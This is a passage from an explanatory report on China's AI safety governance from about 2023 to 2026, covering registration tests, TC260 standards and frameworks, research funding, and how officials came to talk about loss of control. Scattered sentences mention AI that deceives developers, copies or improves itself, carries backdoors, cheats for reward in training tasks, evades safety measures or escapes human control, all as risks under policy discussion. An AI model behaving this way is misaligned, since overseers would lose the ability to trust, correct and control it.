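The tests of the model's answers are weak in a different way, because they combine all the risks into one score. For 14 of the 31 risks, the company needs only 20 questions each in a bank of 2,000. A model could answer every question on one of those risks badly and still pass, because it would lose only about 1% of its marks and is allowed to lose 10%. The company also writes the questions and judges the answers, and the standard doesn't require any questions that disguise a harmful request to get past the model's safeguards. A pass shows that the model usually behaves acceptably when asked the developer's own questions. The tests don't measure capabilities such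 as finding a flaw in software or planning a laboratory procedure, or how the model would act if it had tools and a goal.

### A sentence on long-term risks, and its removal

TC260 did mention such dangers in a 2024 document tied to registration. One sentence tells providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks from malware and biological or chemical weapons. This was a notable step beyond content safety for a document of this kind.

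But the sentence is in chapter 4, and the assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, so a company could submit a complete report without mentioning any of these dangers. The list of 31 risks doesn't name them either, although an answer that helped someone build a weapon might count as endangering national security or another person's health.

Ng pointed out that the first draft of a national standard based on the document, from May 2024, dropped this brief mention of long-term risks. The final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), also omits it. This version took effect on 1 November 2025 and is the current reference for registration. TC260 proposed this standard too, and had meanwhile discussed frontier risks at length in its voluntary Framework, so the omission does not show that the committee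 had lost interest. But the subject moved from the document companies use to register to one they don't have to follow.

The successor keeps the 31 risks and all the pass marks in the table. Most of the detailed tests are now in an appendix "for reference", although the 90% mark for the model's answers remains a requirement in the main text. Companies must now sample each type of training data separately, so for a model trained on text and images they must sample 4,000 items of each. The drafters dropped a 2024 requirement to assess the supply chain for chips and software. They added rules that models running on a user's device must have a local filter and a way to receive security updates.

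They also told companies to inspect models regularly for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when it receives a certain input. Backdoors are a technical safety problem not necessarily related to content, and random sampling of training data would probably miss them. Assessors are supposed to review the company's technical plans and inspection records, which would show whether it had looked for backdoors but not whether its search was effective.

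### Censorship or a basis for oversight

The texts give a good deal of support to the objection that all this is censorship under the name of safety. Sheehan considers information control a central goal of all three rules, and the registry covers services according to their power over public opinion, not their capacity to cause physical harm. The 2024 standard recommends at least 200 filter keywords for each political and public-order risk and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, with no minimum for the other categories. *The State of AI Safety in China* found that the safety projects of several influential industry associations were also mainly about content and data security.

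Still, "censorship" is too narrow a word for rules that also cover delivery workers' rest, hidden price discrimination, consent for face-swapping and leaks of personal data. Ng answers the objection by arguing that regulators could also use the registry and self-assessment for frontier risks if they became worried about them, for instance by asking developers to test whether a model helps with biological weapons. Sheehan similarly compares the registry to scaffolding that makes each new rule easier to build. By 2024 the CAC had a list of public services, information about their training data, a power to inspect and a routine in which named managers sign test results, so a regulator could add a test for dangerous abilities to an existing system.

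But the reply is about what regulators could do, and they had an opportunity to do it in the successor standard. The drafters had more than a year to turn a sentence on weapons and self-replication into tests, and they removed it. Such tests were also harder to write than a list of keywords, and CAICT and others were developing some outside the registration system. The exemption for models that a company uses only internally is a further limit, because an AI system could escape its developer's control before any public launch. The CAC had built a working process for checking public AI services, but up to the 2025 standard it used that process almost entirely for content, data and consumer protection.

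## Public money for safety research, 2021 to 2026

The 14th Five-Year Plan attached no money to its clause on AI safety technology, but from 2021 China's science funders offered grants for some of the research it could have covered. These grants were for defending models against attack and explaining how models reach their answers. In January 2024 the funders added grants for aligning language models with human values. Funding for all these topics was small compared with funding for AI in general. The topics are taken from calls for proposals, and the projects the funders later chose may have been different.

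### How the state pays for research

NSFC's largest category of grants, the General Program, is open to scientists in many fields. About 12% of applications to it succeeded in 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026). NSFC also runs themed programmes, in which it lists research directions and applicants define their own question within one of them.

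The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) commissions more specific results. Besides its national key research and development programmes in many fields, it runs an AI project under "Science and Technology Innovation 2030", a group of long-term national projects. *科技部关于发布科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南的通知* (2021), the notice that opened the 2021 round, requires teams to submit an outline of about 3,000 characters and then a full proposal that covers every performance target listed for the task. Except in basic theory, teams in that round also had to raise at least two yuan from other sources for every yuan of central government money, a condition that favours teams with an industrial partner.

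Cities provide smaller sums. Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025), issued jointly with Shanghai AI Laboratory, offers 500,000 yuan per one-year project for work such as robots that teach themselves new skills. One research direction is models that evolve on their own through continual learning and feedback from their surroundings. Its description contains no safety condition, although TC260 had named self-modifying AI as a long-term risk in 2024.

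### The calls that named safety problems

In a funding call published four months after the five-year plan, the Ministry of Science and Technology (2021) planned to spend 534 million yuan on 21 AI tasks, most of them on chips, circuit design, medicine, farming and epidemic control. Task 2.6 was the closest to AI security. Teams were to train models jointly across many devices without exposing private data. They were also to detect and resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a model misreads them) and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data). Another task, on causal reasoning, listed safety, robustness and interpretability among the qualities its methods should improve.

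If the 21 tasks shared the money equally, each would receive about 25 million yuan. Defence against attacks was only one of four research topics in task 2.6, so an equal share for that topic would be about 6 million yuan. The other three topics were about protecting data, which fits the cybersecurity reading of the plan's clause.

MOST's draft for the following year, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南建议* (2022), includes a task on the theory of more general AI, which lists "safe and trustworthy" AI among the bottlenecks that researchers should overcome. The next task covers "explainable" models of how learners think and feel, intended for use in schools, so a keyword search for safety research could wrongly include it.

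NSFC's longest-running contribution is a programme on explainable and generalisable AI methods. Its *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023) listed adversarial examples and backdoors under "Privacy-preserving machine learning methods", after several encryption techniques. The 2024 guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2024年度项目指南*, renamed the corresponding direction 人工智能的安全性问题 ("AI safety/security problems"). It kept several of the privacy topics and added data poisoning and ways to rate the fairness and reliability of models, including large ones. A count of calls by heading would show a new safety topic in 2024, although much of its content was at least a year old.

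NSFC wanted the "explainable" programme to produce better theory of why deep learning works and new methods that combine learning with explicit rules. Safety researchers could use both, but NSFC did not ask in either year for tools that examine a large model's internal workings to find out whether it is deceiving its users.

NSFC included alignment in a separate call on generative AI, which took applications in January 2024. *The State of AI Safety in China* lists the call as NSFC's first offer of funding for value alignment projects. One research direction in NSFC's *“生成式人工智能基础研究”专项项目申请指南* covers alignment techniques that follow "human values", work in new situations and withstand attack. It does not mention core socialist values, so a team could study the general technical problem. Another direction covers automatic evaluation of a model's output on six qualities, including harmlessness.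 NSFC also gave the safety of generated content as a reason for the programme, so a team working on content safety could have applied too.

Concordia AI also lists a joint scheme between NSFC and the telecoms company China Unicom. One of its 19 directions covered large speech synthesis models, including their value alignment and bias.

| Call | Planned money | Part related to safety | Research question |
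|---|---|---|---|
| MOST, AI project, 2021 | 534 million yuan in all | 1 of 21 tasks, and part of another | Adversarial examples and data poisoning; causal methods for safer and more robust models |
| NSFC, explainable AI, 2023 | 25 to 30 grants of about 800,000 yuan; 6 to 8 of about 3 million | 1 of 10 directions for the smaller grants | Adversarial examples and backdoors, as part of privacy |
| NSFC, generative AI, 2024 | 6 grants of 500,000 yuan | 2 of 6 directions | Value and safety alignment; automatic evaluation |
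| NSFC, explainable AI, 2024 | About 25 grants of up to 800,000 yuan; about 6 of about 3 million | 1 of 11 directions for the smaller grants | Data poisoning, backdoors, adversarial examples, fairness and reliability |
| NSFC and China Unicom, by May 2024 | 2.6 million yuan per project | 1 of 19 directions | Speech synthesis, including alignment and bias |

The numbers of grants for 2023 come from the Chinese text of that year's NSFC call, *关于发布可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2023年度项目指南的通告*. Concordia AI notes a similar call in 2022.

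Safety was more prominent in a special programme on data science and AI that NSFC announced in November 2024. The application guide, *“数据科学与人工智能前沿探索”专项项目申请指南*, lists incomplete rules for governance and safety among the weaknesses of Chinese AI. One of the programme's three main research aims is a "reliable and controllable" framework for governance and safety. The other two are the data science behind AI and "disruptive" generative technology.

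The explainable AI programme continued in 2025 and 2026. NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* covers large generative models, brain-inspired AI and uses in physics, health and materials science. Like the 2023 guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026) lists poor robustness and interpretability as basic problems of deep learning. However, there was also a strong emphasis on applications. The University of Marburg's *China’s AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) describes a recent NSFC call with modest funding for each of many projects on generative AI in fields such as fusion energy and biomanufacturing.

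### What equal shares would give

Two of the calls that Concordia AI listed in May 2024 allow a rough estimate of what NSFC was offering for safety. The generative AI call was worth 3 million yuan, and the smaller grants in the 2024 explainable AI call were worth 20 million. If every direction within a call received the same amount, safety would get

3 million × 2/6 + 20 million × 1/11 ≈ 1.0 million + 1.8 million = 2.8 million yuan,

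or about $390,000. The China Unicom scheme is left out because Concordia AI gives only a sum per project.

The estimate is only an illustration, because NSFC did not promise each direction an equal share. In the generative AI call, six grants were available for six directions, which suggests one each, but the guide doesn't require it. In the other call, about 25 grants were available for 11 directions, or slightly more than two per direction. One more safety grant than average would add up to 800,000 yuan to the estimate. NSFC could also have found no safety proposal good enough to fund. The 20 million yuan is a maximum, since it assumes that every grant would be as large as the rules allowed.

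The estimate also leaves out the larger grants in the 2024 explainable AI call. NSFC planned about six of these, at about 3 million yuan each, and none of the eight research directions for them was about safety. Including their total of about 18 million yuan lowers the share for safety in that call from about 9% to less than 5%.

The total also depends on what counts as safety research. Harmlessness was only one of six qualities in the direction on automatic evaluation, so counting a sixth of that direction would reduce the generative AI part from 1 million yuan to less than 600,000. A broader definition could include the 2024 direction on the theory of deep learning, which covered robustness, and add 1.8 million yuan to the total. The grants ran for one year for generative AI and three years for the others, so 2.8 million yuan is not an annual budget.

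The largest unknown is research that scientists proposed themselves under the general programmes, which these calls do not cover. The calls are therefore better evidence of what NSFC chose to promote than of everything it funded. Yicai Global reports that NSFC will fund more than 69,560 projects across all fields in 2026. If one in a thousand were about AI safety, there would be about 70, compared with four or five in the worked example.

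### Proposals for a minimum share

According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, Chinese experts were discussing minimum funding levels for AI safety research by the spring of 2024. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, an international paper of October 2023, had proposed that companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Its authors included Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University.

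A third of MOST's 2021 call would have been 178 million yuan, about seven times an equal share for the whole of task 2.6. A third of NSFC's 2024 explainable AI call would have been nearly 13 million yuan, also about seven times the estimate for its safety direction. The generative AI call would have met the one-third target exactly, because two of its six directions concerned safety, but they would have received only 1 million yuan.

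Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, argued for more spending in Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026). Zhang called global investment in keeping AI under control far from adequate and said that most research money for nuclear power plants now goes to safety, but did not name a minimum for AI. The comparison supports a large share in principle but does not show how large, because reactors are a mature technology and their owners have less to gain from research on making them more powerful than AI companies do.

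A fixed share would also need a strict definition of safety. NSFC's 2024 direction on AI safety incorporated much of an earlier direction on privacy, and a funder under pressure to meet a quota could relabel existing work in the same way.

Neither MOST's 2021 call nor NSFC's calls for 2023 and 2024 reserve a minimum share of funding for safety, and there is no public sign that a ministry has adopted one since. Concordia AI found that unofficial expert drafts of an AI law include a milder measure, tax credits for "safety governance" research or equipment. The credits would make such spending cheaper, but each company would still decide how much to spend.

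### Researchers outside the institutions

EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites Concordia AI's count of 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. Universities housed 20 of the 28 main research groups. No published figure shows how much money reaches researchers outside universities, state institutes and companies.

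Both of NSFC's 2024 calls on generative and explainable AI required applicants to have a senior professional title and an employer registered with NSFC as a host institution. Postdoctoral researchers at Chinese research stations, graduate students and people without an employer could not apply to lead a project. Shanghai opened its research direction on self-evolving models to any organisation in the city, even one without legal personality, but a person working alone would still have been ineligible.

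Private money is hard to trace. In an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, quoted by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino described independent safety researchers as having "basically no money". Chinese charities received 14.6 billion yuan for scientific research in 2023, nearly 10% of all donations, but the published data do not separate out AI safety. Foreign nonprofits must either register an office in China or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner, whose bank account must handle the funds. Under these rules, a small group without an established partner would struggle to receive foreign support.

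In November 2026, one such group was looking for donations and investment. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) describes a plan to check the practice tasks that outside suppliers sell to Chinese AI companies for training models. A badly designed task can teach a model to cheat for its reward instead of doing the work. CMLKevin and Sun informally estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. They have an interest in showing that resources are short, but they also teach courses that employees of these companies attend.

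## How frontier risks entered official statements, 2023 to 2024

While the CAC was writing tests for chatbots, several of China's best-known computer scientists were warning about much larger dangers. Between April 2023 and July 2024, some of their concerns, above all loss of control, entered statements by ministers, the Premier and Xi Jinping. The statements were short, many were for foreign audiences, and none imposed duties on companies.

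### The scientists' warnings

In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory and is a dean at Peking University, co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Gao's team described a system that uses each improvement to itself to make further ones, until it is far beyond human understanding. They argued that without enough countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". As Sheehan points out, researchers abroad had made the same argument for years. But Gao had unusual access to the leadership. In 2018 Gao led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the 24 or so officials at the top of the Party, and in 2024 was still the only scientist to have done so.

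Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, had raised AI safety in talks since about 2020, and did so more often and more urgently after ChatGPT's release. Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua dean and former president of Baidu, also began to speak publicly about the risks. In October 2023 the two joined Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in convening the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), unofficial meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. The meeting's joint statement covered terrorists' use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control over AI that could end in human extinction.

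*The State of AI Safety in China* counts eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to early 2024, only two of which focused on frontier safety. Most participants in the other six were diplomats and military experts.

### The Politburo on general AI

The official summary of the Politburo's 28 April 2023 meeting on the economy included one sentence on 通用人工智能, "general artificial intelligence". In the English version, CGTN's *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023), the leaders call for China to "attach importance" to developing it, build an environment for innovation and "pay attention to risk prevention". The sentence appears between one on electric cars and charging stations and a passage on consumer demand.

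Heide writes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that no earlier Politburo summary had promoted general AI. The Chinese term can mean AGI, but writers also use it for general-purpose systems such as large language models. The *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, explained it as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which suggests something more capable than a chatbot but not necessarily smarter than people.

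South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* reported that China's leaders had "gone public with their concerns" about AGI. The evidence for this was weak, since it consisted of six Chinese characters about preventing risk. The leaders may have meant the content problems addressed in the draft rules for generative AI that the CAC had published 17 days earlier. The city of Beijing's follow-up measures, which Heide describes, were mainly about subsidised computing power and better training data, but they also called for independent tests of models and research on "intent alignment", making a model do what its user means.

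A month later Xi chaired a national security meeting that called for work to "safeguard political security" and for better security governance of internet data and AI, according to The Independent's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for beefed-up national security measures* (2023). On these two occasions in the spring of 2023, the leadership mentioned AI risk first alongside industrial growth and then alongside the security of Party rule, but did not mention loss of control.

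### Human control becomes official language

In October 2023, Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for international rules. One of the principles was to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The science ministry's expert committee had used almost the same wording in its 2021 Ethical Norms. Sheehan sees the initiative as turning one ministry's soft guidance into a principle of the top leadership.

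A few weeks later the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China sent Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science and technology and a former AI researcher. He spoke at the opening session about keeping AI under human control and giving developing countries a stronger voice. China signed the Bletchley Declaration with 28 other parties, including the United States and the European Union. The declaration focused on the risks of frontier AI and called for more research on its safety.

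China gave up little by signing the Bletchley Declaration, which created no new obligations. Chinese officials had also complained repeatedly that other countries might shut China out of international rule-making, which would have been reason enough to attend the summit. Sheehan therefore does not treat the signature as proof that China's top leaders were concerned about AI risks. But the government returned to the subject in May 2024, during Xi's state visit to Paris, when China and France issued a joint statement on AI that referred approvingly to the declaration.

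In November 2023 CAICT, an institute with no regulatory power, published a "blue paper" on governing large models that contained the clearest domestic discussion of loss of control that autumn. CAICT warned that losing control of such models could have catastrophic results, and discussed how well they withstand attack and how far people can understand their inner workings. It recommended aligning models with human values through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind people prefer. Most of the paper, however, dealt with existing concerns about information security and fabricated information.

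### Red lines at Davos and in Beijing

Premier Li Qiang answered a question on AI governance at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. According to Concordia AI's summary, he spoke of "red lines" that AI must not cross if humanity is to avoid existential risks, and said AI should stay under human control and benefit most of mankind. In March, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China wanted to ensure that AI is a force for good, that it is safe, and that its governance is fair. Under safety, he included human control, risk assessment, and systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict.

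The scientists' own red lines are more precise. When IDAIS met in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without human approval
- seek power
- help people develop weapons of mass destruction
- carry out serious cyberattacks
- deceive its developers or regulators

Besides Yao and Zhang, signatories of the dialogues' statements included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI; and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, who signed in a personal capacity.

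Premier Li used the phrase "red line" at Davos two months before the scientists issued their list of five. He could have heard it from AI scientists, who were already recommending red lines in general terms, or used it out of habit, since Chinese officials apply the phrase to many kinds of limits, including the minimum area of farmland.

Ministers took up human control much more readily than catastrophic misuse, and discussion of AI and biological risk came from below ministerial level. In October 2023 Zhang Weiwen, who heads a biosafety centre at Tianjin University, called for training people to manage the risks of combining AI with synthetic biology. In January 2024 a researcher at the State Council's think tank wrote about biosecurity risks from language models and biological design tools. TC260's one sentence on chemical and biological weapons followed in February. Human control is easy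 to endorse in a speech because no government would argue against it. To act on misuse, officials would have to decide which abilities of Chinese models to test and what to do with a model that failed.

### Talks with the United States

Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2023 to open government talks on AI. According to the American summary of their meeting, both leaders saw a need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". In April 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced in China that the talks would cover the risks of advanced AI and how to manage them. Officials from the two countries held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

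The agenda is evidence that both governments were willing to discuss frontier risks, though its wording comes mainly from the American side. Progress afterwards was slow. In late August Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing and raised AI safety with Xi. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, Sullivan and Wang Yi agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time", but they did not set a date.

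### How far the scientists' influence can be shown

Sheehan argues that concern about frontier risks began among elite scientists and then gained ground among policymakers. This is plausible because academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies and officials consult them when drafting policy, whereas company executives dominate the debate on AI policy in the United States.

The best evidence that the scientists' circle influenced official statements is the phrase about human control. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of technology policy, chaired the committee that wrote it into the 2021 norms, and Xi's initiative repeated it two years later. Xue belonged to the circle: he signed a statement at IDAIS and co-wrote *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* with Yao, Zhang, Bengio and others. But the committee published the phrase before ChatGPT and before the first dialogue. The joint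 statements of October 2023 are also unlikely to have shaped Xi's initiative, which came out the same month, because governments seldom draft international initiatives in a few weeks.

The scientists also reached Party audiences directly. In late 2023, Gao published two articles in newspapers run by the Central Party School and the Party's Publicity Department, which are one route by which ideas reach officials. Gao wrote that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity" and called for alignment. Zhu Songchun, head of a Beijing institute for general AI, spoke to delegates of the national political advisory body about loss of control over AI.

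Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024) announced the risks paper's publication in the journal *Science* that May and included a full Chinese translation. On 17 July, while the Central Committee was meeting, the state news agency Xinhua cited the paper in an article on AI agents that might deceive people, get around safety measures and escape control.

This shows that officials could read the warnings and that state media took them seriously, but not that the warnings changed a decision. Neither Sheehan nor Concordia AI cites an official who explains why the government's language changed, and ChatGPT and the British summit would have pushed the language in the same direction. In May 2024, Concordia AI found that top leaders were promoting faster development and stronger safety "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues". Its caution is more persuasive because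 it has a stake in the question, as a policy adviser and co-host of a forum on frontier safety in Beijing in June 2023.

The link to industry is easier to follow. Zhipu's Zhang Peng signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, and in May Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge from the Seoul summit. The scientists themselves had no single position to pass on to officials. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, Gao called AGI a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the new director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, wanted research to shift urgently towards safety.

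### A different emphasis at home

In March 2024, two months after Davos, Li Qiang presented the annual Government Work Report to the National People's Congress. It launched the "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy but did not mention AI governance or red lines. Li also visited AI laboratories around that time, and the published material mentioned safety only briefly, on a slide that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had prepared. Wang Yi raised human control of AI during the congress, but in an interview about foreign policy.

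The contrast suggests that frontier risk was still mainly a diplomatic subject. The omission from the Government Work Report is only limited evidence of this, however, because the report is chiefly an economic plan and may not reflect a leader's concern about safety. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, no work report mentioned AI governance until 2026. The 2025 report therefore omitted it, weeks before Xi called the risks of AI "unprecedented" at a Politburo study session.

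Science minister Yin Hejun's essay in a magazine overseen by the CAC is harder to explain away, because Yin was writing directly about AI for a domestic audience. Yin described AI as the largest variable in national competitiveness and the new focus of competition between great powers, and wanted AI governance to follow the idea that "development is the greatest security". Policy advisers often use a similar Party saying, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Here, *anquan* (security) means the country's strength, which a technological lead protects. The slogan is compatible with the view that an AI system could be dangerous, and Yin also called for "equal emphasis on development and governance". But a ministry choosing between testing longer and launching sooner could easily use the slogan to justify the launch.

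The security services had other priorities. In September 2023 the Minister of State Security described generative AI as a frequent tool of "cognitive and public opinion warfare". An engineer in a legal affairs body of the Central Military Commission wrote that loss of control could threaten humanity's existence, but the article was mostly about political, military and economic security.

### The Third Plenum decision

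The Party's Central Committee met from 15 to 18 July 2024 for its Third Plenum, a meeting held roughly every five years that usually sets economic reforms. The resolution followed on 21 July. Bit Wise, in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, finds AI in four places: as a strategic industry, as a subject for international cooperation, in a passage on generative AI and online opinion, and in this sentence on public security:

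> 加强网络安全体制建设，建立人工智能安全监管制度。

The first half is about strengthening cybersecurity. In the second half, translated word for word, the Party promises to establish (建立) an AI safety/security (人工智能安全) supervision and regulation (监管) system (制度).

The resolution sets a 2029 deadline for its 300 reforms, but little else in the clause could be enforced. The clause does not name a ministry, a type of model or a risk, and Bit Wise describes the resolution as a statement of priorities without specific policies or targets. Party and state bodies must produce some kind of system, but it could be a law, a set of standards or an extension of the CAC's registry.

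#### Which *anquan*?

The surrounding text in the resolution favours Sheehan's reading that the clause refers to large-scale public safety, but the words just before it concern cybersecurity, so it could still refer to security.

The Party said it would "strengthen" its cybersecurity system and "improve" (完善) the management of generative AI, both of which already existed, but would "establish" a system for AI safety. The drafters apparently saw AI safety as something new rather than another name for network defence or content rules. That favours Sheehan's reading, although it doesn't show which dangers they had in mind.

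Official explanations differed. One explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, but no frontier risks. A commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, came much closer to the scientists' concerns and called for research on "frontier safety technology" and ways to keep general-purpose large models controllable. Ng reports that the official study materials, which Xi co-edited, called for preventing risks before they appear, grouped AI with biological security and natural disasters, and referred favourably to the EU's AI legislation and the international safety summits. These materials are the strongest sign that the leadership's idea of AI *anquan* had grown beyond content and cybersecurity, because officials across the country study them to learn what a resolution means.

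The CAC was the regulator most likely to build the system. In an interview on 12 August, its director, Zhuang Rongwen, promised standards for safety testing and emergency response, but the examples of misuse were more familiar ones, such as leaked personal information, false information and violations of intellectual property. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) treats TC260's Framework, published four weeks later, as a first indication of what the system might look like. The Framework did mention AI that escapes human control, but it was voluntary.

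Chinese scholars also offered their own interpretations of the clause. Zhang and Li (2025), two economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, chose the word "security" for the English title of their paper, *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*. They justify the system partly as protection against AI's risks and partly as a way to remove institutional obstacles and open up new sources of economic growth.

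## The AI Safety Governance Framework from version 1.0 to 3.0, 2024 to 2026

Seven weeks after the Party promised an oversight system for AI safety, TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to the risks such a system might cover. Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, dates the release to 9 September 2024 and describes the text as non-binding guidance for developers, service providers and users. TC260 issued a second version in September 2025 and a third in September 2026. All three versions discuss weapons and loss of control, which the tests for registering a chatbot do not cover.

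### Who writes it, and for whom

The CAC guided the drafting of the Framework, but different bodies organised the work on versions 2.0 and 3.0. The national computer emergency response centre, which deals with attacks on Chinese networks, organised version 2.0, according to the official notice in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. TC260 itself organised version 3.0, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names a state institute for cyberspace research and the CAC's centre for data and technical support among the participants. Companies also contributed to version 2.0, including Alibaba and Huawei, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025).

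Officially, the Framework is a technical document from a standards committee, but *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, says that "the Chinese government" drafted version 2.0. According to Geopolitechs, this arrangement lets the CAC keep its influence over AI policy through yearly updates without rushing to write new binding rules.

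Sheehan and Singer considered whether the Framework is mainly diplomacy and concluded that its main audience is domestic. If it were mainly diplomacy, it would be weak evidence of what Chinese regulators intend to do. TC260 did write version 1.0 to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and published it with an English translation. But the CAC released version 2.0 at its own annual cybersecurity week, and China took a different AI initiative to the United Nations a week later. Much of the advice also has no diplomatic use, such as version 1.0's advice that hospitals and government offices choose strong passwords and back up their data. Version 3.0 has more for foreign readers, including a role in global rule-making for the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization, but the CAC again launched it at cybersecurity week.

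### From a risk to a remedy

In every version, TC260 sorts risks into classes, matches technical measures to them, and adds governance measures for officials, companies and the public, followed by practical guidelines.

Weapons are one example of how TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) moves from a risk to measures against it. The risk is that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The technical measures are to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training sets and to improve the tracing of what customers use a system for. Under the governance measures, officials should restrict the use of AI by particular users and in particular settings, and should register systems whose computing and reasoning power passes "a certain threshold". The guidelines advise providers to reserve the right,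 in their contracts, to cut off customers who misuse the service. A company could act on most of this, but TC260 gave no figure for the threshold and no way to check that a training set was free enough of sensitive data.

From the start, the framework's remedies were more specific for some risks than for others. Version 1.0 lists 26 risks. For the four that concern data, TC260 proposed six technical measures, many of which amount to obeying existing rules on privacy, copyright and exports. For the six that concern models and algorithms, such as unexplainable decisions and invented facts, it proposed two measures, which were to keep improving explainability and to adopt secure development standards. TC260 could be specific about data because China already had laws on it, whereas nobody knew how to make a large model fully explainable.

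### Three classes of risk

*Inherent* risks come from flaws in the technology, including its models, data and computing facilities. Data poisoning, for example, makes the finished model unreliable for everyone who uses it.

*Application* risks arise when people misuse AI on purpose or deploy it badly. For instance, a company might give an AI agent more permissions than its task requires, so that someone who steals the agent's login can open files unrelated to that task.

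*Derivative* risks are the wider effects of AI on society, the environment and ethics, such as job losses from automation. In version 3.0 this class also includes AI that escapes human control.

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* identifies the derivative class of risks as new in 2025. Geopolitechs says version 1.0 had this class too, but in that version TC260 put social disruption under "ethical risks", within the application class.

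In versions 1.0 and 3.0, TC260 counts foreign export controls that cut China off from chips, software and tools as an inherent risk. Engineers would not expect this, since a chip embargo doesn't make any model more likely to fail. The controls are an *anquan* problem in the sense of national security, which the Framework has kept alongside the technical senses.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
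|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 9 September 2024 | 15 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Risk classes | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | Inherent, application, derivative |
| Grading | Calls for grading AI systems | Five risk levels, set by use, level of intelligence and scale | Grades by the same three factors |
| Main additions | – | Labour effects, misuse of open-source models, more on weapons | Agents, embodied AI and AI-driven cyberattacks as separate categories; an appendix on managing agents |
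| Loss of control | A future risk, last in the list | A sudden "leap" in intelligence; a new principle of preventing loss of control | A box on behaviour that models have already shown; a warning about self-improvement |
| Guidelines arranged by | Developer, provider and user | Stage of the life cycle | Stage of the life cycle |

### Jobs, open models and weapons in version 2.0

The first version was more practical than commentators suggest when they describe the second as a change of kind. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, sees a move from a static list of risks to managing AI over its whole life cycle, and Geopolitechs calls version 1.0 a "declaration" and version 2.0 an "instruction manual". One of Geopolitechs' examples of the new detail is a mechanism for returning to an earlier version of a model, but TC260 had already recommended this in 2024.

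The change on employment was clearer. Version 1.0 referred vaguely to AI transforming "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". By 2025 the drafters expected a "significant decline in demand for traditional labor". They published this only weeks after the State Council, in its "AI+" opinions, told officials to spread AI through the economy, a policy likely to increase the risk the Framework now listed.

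TC260 also gave more attention to open-source models, which Chinese companies had been releasing in large numbers. Flaws in such a model can spread to every product built on it, a danger TC260 had already described for foundation models in general. The newer concern was that criminals could use open models to train "malicious models". TC260 proposed strengthening the assessment of how flaws spread, a countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. It would do little to stop criminals, who can retrain a model after its developer has assessed it.

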